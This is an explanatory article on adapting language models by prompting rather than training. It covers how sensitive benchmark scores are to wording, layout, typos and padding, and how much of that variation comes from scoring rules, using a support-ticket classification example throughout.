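# Prompting Instead of Training: Sensitivity to Wording, the Labour of Tuning, and the Gap Between Benchmark Scores and Reliable Use

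## What does it mean to prompt a model instead of training it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training, and on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the input itself. People can adapt the model to a particular job by training it further, which changes the weights, or by prompting it, which changes only the text. To prompt it, the user writes instructions and perhaps adds a few examples, so the same network can translate a letter and then sort an inbox.

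Prompting is cheap and fast, but a model's answers can change with meaningless details, such as a line break. A prompt that does well on test questions can also do badly in daily use.

Suppose a kitchen appliance company receives 5,000 support tickets a month. It wants to label each one "refund", "fault" or "other", so that refund requests go to the accounts team and faults go to the technicians. A short program can do this by prompting a model. It inserts each ticket into a fixed set of instructions, sends the combined text to the model, and routes the ticket by the label the model returns.

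### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then samples a token (picks one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

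The formula contains a setting called temperature, written $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose each category name is a single token, and for one ticket "refund" scores 2.0, "fault" 1.5 and "other" 0, while all other tokens score low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the answer is "refund" 57% of the time, "fault" 35% and "other" 8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "refund" to 72% and reduces "fault" to 27% and "other" to 1%. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

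People who wanted repeatable answers used to set the temperature to 0, but several recent models don't allow this. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, and Moonshot AI fixes the temperature on its kimi-k2.6 model.

A network that has learned only to predict the next token will continue an instruction without necessarily obeying it. After "Sort this ticket", a plausible continuation is another instruction, because lists of instructions are common on the web. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions carried out well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3, its 2020 model. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which its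 40 contractors had written by hand. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to adjust GPT-3's weights, making it more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

Tuning had a large effect. Contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original had solved examples in its prompt. Prompting therefore relies on training that the developer has already done.

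### What goes into a prompt

The fixed part of a prompt, with a slot for each new input, is a prompt template. The company might use this one, where the program replaces the braces with the customer's message:

```
Sort the support ticket into one category: refund, fault or other.

Ticket: {ticket}
Category:
```

Or it might use this one:

```
Sort the support ticket into one category: refund, fault or other. Ticket - {ticket} | Category -
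```

Both templates have the same words in the same order and differ only in line breaks and punctuation. No human clerk would sort a ticket differently because of those differences. Swapping one template for the other is a meaning-preserving change, an edit that doesn't change the task or the correct answer.

Some tickets would be hard for a clerk to classify under either template. "My blender died after a week and I want my money back" is both a fault and a refund request, and the instructions give no rule for choosing. Adding a rule would fix that, but someone has to test whether a colon or a dash works better, because reasoning can't settle it. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) uses a similar support-ticket template to argue that companies should maintain such texts as they maintain software.

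Most commercial services split the prompt into fields. The system prompt holds instructions for the whole conversation, and the user's message holds the current input. The company could put its sorting instruction in the system prompt and send each ticket as a separate message. The network would still receive everything as one sequence of tokens.

It could also add old tickets with their correct categories above the new one. This is called few-shot prompting, while a prompt with instructions but no solved examples is called zero-shot. The examples affect the answer only as part of the text the model continues. They do not change the weights, so the program must send them again with every ticket.

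### What the training alternatives change

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The company would collect tickets with correct categories, and a training algorithm would change the weights in small steps to make the correct category more probable for each ticket. This usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Training on a small set risks what AWS's *FFT*, a page of guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, calls catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before. The hardware is also expensive, because training has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each weight.

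Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round most of that expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small correction to some of them. A network stores its weights in large matrices. If $W_0$ is one such matrix, the adapted model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. In GPT-3 a typical matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. With a "rank" of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, and together they hold 98,304 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and once training ends an engineer can add the product $BA$ into $W_0$, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The saving grows with the number of tasks. A hundred adapted copies of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned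 ones.

Whether the shortcut sacrifices quality depends on how much the model has to learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it was applied to all the network's layers, but fell behind once the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods perform equally well, they leave weight matrices with very different structure.

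Soft prompts are closer to prompting, at least in name. A network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of the input and trained only those, leaving the network frozen. The vectors need not correspond to any word, and the team mostly could not interpret the trained ones. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tests, the method matched full fine-tuning for a T5 model with 11 billion weights but lagged behind it on smaller models. The method is usually called "prompt tuning", which is easily confused with rewording a text prompt. Unlike prompt tuning, rewording needs no access to the network's internals, which customers of a hosted model typically don't have.

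The table compares the options. The memory and storage figures are from Hu and colleagues, for GPT-3. The soft prompt size is from Lester and colleagues, for the largest T5 with a five-vector prompt.

| Option | What changes | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | The input text only | Written instructions, and perhaps a few solved examples | No training; a charge for the prompt's tokens on every call |
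| Soft prompt | Learned vectors in front of the input | Labelled examples and access to the network's internals | A training run; 20,480 numbers to store per task |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to frozen weights | Labelled examples and access to the weights, or a provider that offers the service | 350 GB of memory to train; 35 MB to store per task |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Labelled examples, usually thousands or more | 1.2 TB of memory to train; 350 GB to store per task |

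### Why prompting caught on

Until 2020 the standard way to get a good score on a language task was fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, showed that a large enough model could sometimes come close to fine-tuned scores without it. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 solved examples per task in the prompt and no change to its weights. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples, averaged 69.0. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 reached 71.2% with examples in the prompt and beat the fine-tuned systems of the day.

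"Sometimes" deserves its weight in that account. The best fine-tuned system on SuperGLUE stood at 89.0, some 17 points higher. On one of the eight tasks, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than a coin toss, and the team tried several phrasings without getting a strong result from any. These are figures for a model that had no instruction tuning and could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. They explain why people took up prompting, and they are no guide to what a model of 2026 can do. (When training still wins is a separate question, with newer evidence.)

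A year later, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described writing a prompt as "programming in natural language". They suspected that solved examples often show a model which of its existing skills to apply, rather than teach it anything new. They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With a prompt in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, a version of GPT-3 that they took to have 13 billion weights scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. They then tried a simpler prompt, with "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. With this prompt, the model scored 33.3 with no examples and 27.6 with one.

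This is weaker evidence than its influence suggests. It concerns one task, and on a smaller model the bare layout did not beat the ten-example prompt. Brown and colleagues had also reported a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-weight model with 64 examples, a condition that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat. Examples clearly helped. But the experiment did establish that rearranging the request could raise a model's apparent skill at translation by almost 15 points. The comparison with programming is apt for the freedom it describes, but prompts lack a programming language's fixed rules for what each symbol does.

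Prompting has become more economical since. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models at the end of 2026, accepts a million tokens at once and costs $8 per million tokens of input. If the template and a typical ticket come to 200 tokens, sending the company's 5,000 monthly tickets costs $8. Adding twenty solved examples of 100 tokens each would raise that to $88. Output costs an additional $40 per million tokens. The bill is trivial for a business of this size, and the company can change the instructions and see the effect the same day.

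### What a benchmark score leaves out

The company needs a test to find out whether its prompt works. A benchmark is a test made of a fixed set of questions with known answers. The tester chooses a template, runs each question through the model, marks each answer right or wrong by a set rule, and reports the share that are right. If staff label 200 old tickets by hand and the model's labels match theirs on 184, the score is 92%.

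That 92% applies to only one template. If the company measured it with the first layout above, it still doesn't know how well the model would do with the second, or with a version in which a colleague has replaced "sort" with "classify". The French translation scores show how much such a choice can change the result, at least for a model from 2020.

The score may also come from a single run. Sampling at ordinary temperatures can change an answer from one run to the next, and greedy decoding does not fully prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs, according to tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026). All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause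 to the way servers group requests. Group size varies with traffic and changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. A one-word category leaves little room for such variation, except on tickets like the one about the blender, where "refund" and "fault" may be nearly tied. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are more vulnerable, since an early difference can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changes in group size and hardware could shift these models' accuracy even under greedy decoding.

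Real inputs may also differ from the test set. The 200 test tickets are old, and next month's customers may ask about a product launched since staff labelled the tickets, paste in an entire email thread, or write in Portuguese. Public benchmarks can differ even more from actual use. When Ouyang and colleagues examined customers' prompts from OpenAI's test interface, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks and tested the resulting models on customers' prompts. Contractors preferred those models to a common baseline less than 30% of the time, compared with 73% for the model tuned on human feedback. Even these prompts came from people trying the system out, because the team excluded data from customers using it in production.

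## How much do scores move when only the wording or layout changes?

The appliance company's two ticket templates differ only in layout. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much such differences change a model's score. Their method, FormatSpread, produces many layouts of one prompt, scores the model with each, and reports the gap between the best and worst scores.

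### Changing only the layout

A small grammar defines which layouts count as equivalent. A template consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Ticket", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the capital letters in a descriptor, the spaces or line breaks between fields, and the numbering of answer options, for instance from "(A)" to "[I]". It can't replace a descriptor with a synonym. If $m(p)$ is a model's accuracy on the test set with format $p$, the spread is

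$$\max_p m(p) - \min_p m(p)$$

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers, so the team used Thompson sampling, which concentrates a limited number of trials on the most promising candidates. The software tallies right and wrong answers for each format and uses the tally to estimate a range of plausible accuracies (a Beta distribution). In each round, it draws a random value from every format's range, tests the format with the highest draw on a few new questions, and updates that format's tally. Formats that start badly soon stop receiving questions. Half the trials are used to find the best format, and the other half to find the worst by testing the format with the lowest draw instead. With 51,200 answers, this method came within one point of the true spread between the best and worst formats.

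Improving a format step by step doesn't work well. When the team made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what you would expect if the three scores were in random order.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. Across ten random formats per task, the median spread on Llama 2 and Falcon models was 7.5 points. The 76-point spread featured in their abstract came from a single task on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and is a poor guide to the typical task. Large effects were still fairly common, as a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

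One task asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerns. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

A spread also depends on how many formats the tester tries, because an extra format can widen the gap between best and worst but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, the median for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was 17.1 points and the maximum 87.6. For GPT-3.5 the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56.2. The team scored GPT-3.5 by matching its text and Llama 2 by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. (Whether such scoring rules inflate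 the spread is a separate question.)

Layout could also change which model looked better. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Using the same template for every model therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, since the template may suit one model better than another.

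### Typos, padding and paraphrases on newer models

FormatSpread's models date from 2023, and it left the wording alone. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta that they revised in October 2026, tried a wider range of changes on newer models. They used four families of change:

- Word-level changes damage the text, with typos, missing function words, split or merged words, and stray spaces.
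- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the question, a job the team gave to GPT-4o.

The team counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions from the four riskiest word-level changes and found five failures. One kind of failure came from splitting the phrase "greater than", which damaged the question's logic. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's on 94% of it. The altered questions nearly always remained answerable, but many were unpleasant to read. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than in most customers' typing.

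Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The table gives the average results on these six with no solved examples in the prompt. Each loss is in percentage points and comes from the most harmful change in its family.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Word-level loss | Padding loss | Augmentation loss | Paraphrasing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
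| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

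For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful word-level change was random runs of spaces, which lowered its score by 6.5 points. Typos alone lowered it by 4.3 points, and the worst kind of paraphrase by only 0.4. If that pattern holds for support tickets, a badly typed ticket is more likely to be a problem than an unusually worded one. The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of benchmarks, since resampling them gives a 95% interval of 4.2 to 10.1 points for word-level changes and 0 to 1.5 for paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a paraphrase from GPT-4o may be tidier than the original question and therefore easier for a model to answer, so paraphrases by hurried people could do more harm.

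GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Typos and missing function words lowered its score by 8 or 9 points, and padding barely changed it. The other ten changes, which range from adding a persona to putting a space beside each punctuation mark, each lowered it by between 3.6 and 5.7 points. Such similar drops from such different edits suggest a common cause, perhaps the test setup or the original questions, and make it hard to attribute the losses to paraphrasing in particular.

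Larger models were not consistently steadier. Padding lowered Qwen3 8B's score much more than that of the smaller Qwen3 4B, and word-level changes lowered the score of every model in the table by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Changes can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45 points.

The remaining two benchmarks require longer answers, and the team ran them only on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged text into its programs, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the programs failed to run. This matters to anyone who wants working code, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding reduced Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama's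 from 53.8% to 65.6%.

### Changes in rank

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two adjacent models swapped places. This figure does not cover Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

Rank correlation shows more clearly how much the rankings changed. It equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, and with six models a single swap of neighbours lowers it to 0.94. With no solved examples in the prompt, spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, so the order barely changed. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, roughly the effect of the top model dropping to fourth place. This matters when choosing between two models with similar scores, but a lead of 20 points would hold under most of the changes in the study.

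### Does reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to notice a typo and work out what the writer meant. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Without written reasoning, these changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. With it, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%. The loss shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4, a statistically detectable but very small benefit. (Both starting scores are higher than the 78.6% in the table, in part because this analysis left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer from the model's output.)

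Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, got the opposite result with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. In 10% of words, they replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high.

Two features of the experiment weaken that contrast. The GPT-5.4 test used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the extra loss with reasoning amounts to about 22 answers out of 400. Some of the typos also changed numbers, and a model cannot reason its way back to the original mathematics problem from a wrong digit. On four smaller models, swapping characters turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when the swap affected a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of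 mathematical expressions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither experiment gives much evidence that reasoning protects against messy input.

Adding filler words lowered scores much less than misspelling words did. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 9B on school mathematics problems, and it scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers such as "um" added, and 56.9% with letters swapped in 10% of words.

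### When the average hides the changes

All these figures compare average scores, which can stay the same even when many individual answers change. To detect such changes, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to the prompt.

Suppose a tester asks $n$ questions under several phrasings, once each, and records 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p_i$ be the share of phrasings under which the model gets question $i$ right, and let $\mu$ be its overall accuracy, the average of all the $p_i$. The variance of a set of ones and zeros with average $\mu$ is $\mu(1-\mu)$, or $\mu - \mu^2$. Adding and subtracting the average of $p_i^2$ splits it in two:

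$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^2 - \mu^2\right)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt effects}}$$

The difficulty term is the variance of the $p_i$. It is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The prompt term is zero if rephrasing never changes whether an answer is right, and largest if the model answers every question correctly under half the phrasings.

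Here is an example with four questions and four phrasings:

| Question | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Share right ($p_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Every phrasing scores 50%, so the spread is zero and FormatSpread would report no sensitivity. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Questions A and B contribute nothing to the prompt term, while C and D contribute 0.25 each, for an average of 0.125 across the four questions. Half the variance therefore comes from phrasing. If C and D were real support tickets, the company would send them to different departments depending on which template it had chosen, and it could not detect this from its accuracy figure.

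In Brittlebench, prompt effects accounted for roughly half the variance in scores for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. By benchmark, they accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty mattered more on the other four multiple-choice tests.

These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because the team ran each version of each question only once. Suppose a model ignored phrasing but answered one question at random, with a 50% chance of being right. Its answers would vary across phrasings just as they do for C and D, and the formula would attribute that variation to the prompt. Separating the effect of phrasing from chance requires running the same prompt several times. The team set Claude Opus 4.5's temperature to 0 to limit the problem, though this doesn't remove all variation between runs.

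The shares also depend on which edits the tester chooses. Heavier typos would raise them for every model, so "half the variance" describes these models under this set of edits. The shares don't measure total variance. A model that gets 98% of answers right has little variance to divide, so even a large prompt share would involve only a few questions.

### Measuring sensitivity one question at a time

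Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a simpler score for individual questions. They take every pair of phrasings of a question and find the fraction of pairs in which one phrasing gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. The average over all questions is the PromptSensiScore. In the example above, four of the six pairs disagree on each of questions C and D, so the score is one third. For right-or-wrong answers, the PromptSensiScore equals the prompt term of the variance multiplied by $2k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of phrasings, so the two methods measure the same thing on different scales.

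Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on four benchmarks with 12 prompts each. Llama 3 70B's scores varied least between prompts, but size did not generally predict sensitivity, since Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the variation, and most of the improvement came with the first example.

Both measures require correct answers to compare against. The appliance company has 200 labelled tickets and thousands of unlabelled ones, and Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, offer a measure that it could use on all of them. Suppose the program classifies ticket $x$ under many rephrasings of the instructions, and $q_c(x)$ is the share of rephrasings that produce category $c$. With $C$ categories, the sensitivity of the ticket is

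$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_c q_c(x)\ln q_c(x)$$

Sensitivity is the entropy of the answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the model labels the blender ticket "refund" for all 30 rephrasings, the ticket's sensitivity is 0. If 15 rephrasings produce "refund" and 15 produce "fault", it is 0.63, and an even three-way split gives 1.

Low sensitivity doesn't imply accuracy, because a model that labels every ticket "other" has a sensitivity of 0. Errica and colleagues therefore add a measure called consistency, which does require correct labels. For two tickets $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same category, it is

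$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|q_c(x) - q_c(x')\right|$$

Suppose staff classify the blender ticket as a refund request. If the model labels that ticket "refund" for half the rephrasings and "fault" for the other half, but always labels another refund request correctly, the pair's consistency is 0.5. High sensitivity with high consistency means that the rephrasings cause similar mistakes across the whole category, which suggests that the prompt needs revising. Low consistency means that the same rephrasings cause different mistakes on different tickets, and the model itself may be the problem.

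The team used these measures to repair a prompt. They asked Llama 3 70B to classify questions by the kind of answer each one required, using 30 rephrasings of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as when Hawaii became a state. The benchmark classifies dates as "Number", a rule the instructions hadn't mentioned. After the team added a sentence stating the rule, accuracy on those ten questions rose from 51% to 86%. They tested the fix on the same questions that had suggested it, so the gain probably overstates the benefit for new ones. Still, it shows that some sensitivity comes from gaps in the instructions.

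Open-ended answers have no categories to count. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, look at probabilities instead. They take the answer that a model gave to one version of a prompt and compute how much its probability changes when they substitute another version:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x_i)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are versions of one prompt, $y_j$ is the model's answer to $x_j$, and $L_j$ is the length of that answer in tokens. The index can detect a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same, but the tester needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

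Across eight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the most disruptive kind of change depended on the task. For Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, changing the template gave an index of 1.11, against 0.11 for paraphrases and 0.09 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect, at 0.25, against 0.15 for templates. Chatterjee and colleagues used minor spelling errors, whereas Brittlebench's default setting could damage half the words in a question, so their low figure for spelling does not contradict Brittlebench.

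### The worst case for a user

A user who types a question once gets the result of one wording and never sees the average. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, estimated how badly this could turn out. They took a set of varied user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. A model judge then compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. If $s(i,p)$ is that estimate for request $i$ with wording $p$, the worst-prompt score is

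$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_p s(i,p)$$

FormatSpread averages over questions and then finds the worst format, while Cao and colleagues find the worst wording of each request and then average, so their worst score can only be equal or lower. In the four-question example, FormatSpread's best and worst scores are both 50%. Cao and colleagues' method gives a worst score of 25% and a best of 75%, because questions C and D each fail under some phrasing and succeed under another.

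The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model averaged 29.2% across all wordings. Its worst-prompt score was 9.4% and its best-prompt score was 54.9%, slightly above the 50% that would mean equality with GPT-4 Turbo. No actual user would experience either extreme, since that would require using the worst or the best of 11 wordings on every request. Inconsistent judging also widens the gap, because the lowest of 11 noisy scores tends to be too low and the highest too high.

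The worst wordings followed almost no pattern across models. The same version of a request was the worst for all three Llama 2 models only 2% of the time, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance. A list of phrasings to avoid for one model would therefore be little use for another, even within the same family.

### Other tests from late 2026

Two other studies from late 2026 ran narrower tests than Brittlebench. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how structurally novel a model's output is, compares six wordings of one creative prompt, with ten responses from each model to each new wording. One model averaged 5.16 with the benchmark's standard wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the other five, so the standard wording gave that model its lowest average. It is harder to establish that the six wordings mean the same thing than it would be on a multiple-choice test. None of them explicitly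 asks for something unfamiliar, but a creative prompt has no correct answer to check against, and a small difference in connotation might reasonably change what a writer produces.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a steadier result. Its questions ask what to protect first, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 questions once, and 262 of the rewrites passed a check by model judges. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their overall behaviour on the rewritten questions. This is evidence that the average is stable, but it does not show how many individual choices changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the four-question example.

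## Does the variation come from the model or from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have often mistaken scoring errors for changes in the model, and that recent models are much steadier than the published spreads suggest. They give the example of a question about a novel whose correct answer is "50 years". A model answers "50 years" under one template and "Fifty years" under another. A common scoring rule counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so it gives the second answer half marks.

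### How a scoring rule can create a spread

Most of the older studies used answer matching, which scores answers by a fixed rule. For multiple-choice questions, the rule often compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, before the model has written anything.

Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters works if a bare letter is the natural way to continue the prompt. One of Hua and colleagues' templates ends with "Response:", so a letter fits. Another tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will put nearly all its probability on "I", and the rule then compares the tiny probabilities left for the four letters. The most probable of these letters may not be the option the model would have named. Accuracy could therefore differ between the two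 templates even if the model would have named the same option in both.

Rules that search the model's text for an answer can also score it wrongly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same set of answers to mathematics problems. A strict rule that looked for a marked final-answer line found 1,159 correct answers, and a rule that took the last number in the text found 1,192. A looser set of patterns found only 720, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

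Rule-based checkers reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that a rule accepted 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule can reject even a correct multiple-choice answer if the model writes out the text of the option instead of its letter.

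A scoring rule that missed the same share of correct answers under every template would lower the scores without creating a spread between templates. The objection therefore holds only if templates change the form of the answers. Hua and colleagues tested this by scoring models in two ways.

### What happened when a model did the marking

They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from up to six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, with greedy decoding. They scored the answers by rule-based matching where a rule was available, and again with a model judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

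The largest change came on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Under answer matching, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-weight model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which must be a slip, since twelve scores that far apart would have a deviation of at least 0.03.)

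Model rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models scored by matching | Answer matching | Model judge, same models | Model judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
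| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | none | no rule available | not applicable | 0.81 |

The two middle columns of scores are the fair comparison because they cover the same models. Adding the three commercial models makes the rankings look steadier because those models stay ahead of the small ones. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models averaged 94% to 96%, while the small models averaged 83% to 90%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation among the four small models was only 0.50 even with the judge, so their order still depended a good deal on the template.

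On the multiple-choice tests, switching to a judge meant both that the model wrote out its answer and that another model read it. The improvement therefore shows that comparing option probabilities is a poor way to find out what a model would say, but it doesn't show that only a model judge can fix this. On MATH, the rankings were as stable with a matching rule as with the judge, which suggests that a rule can work too. That rule simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the reference.

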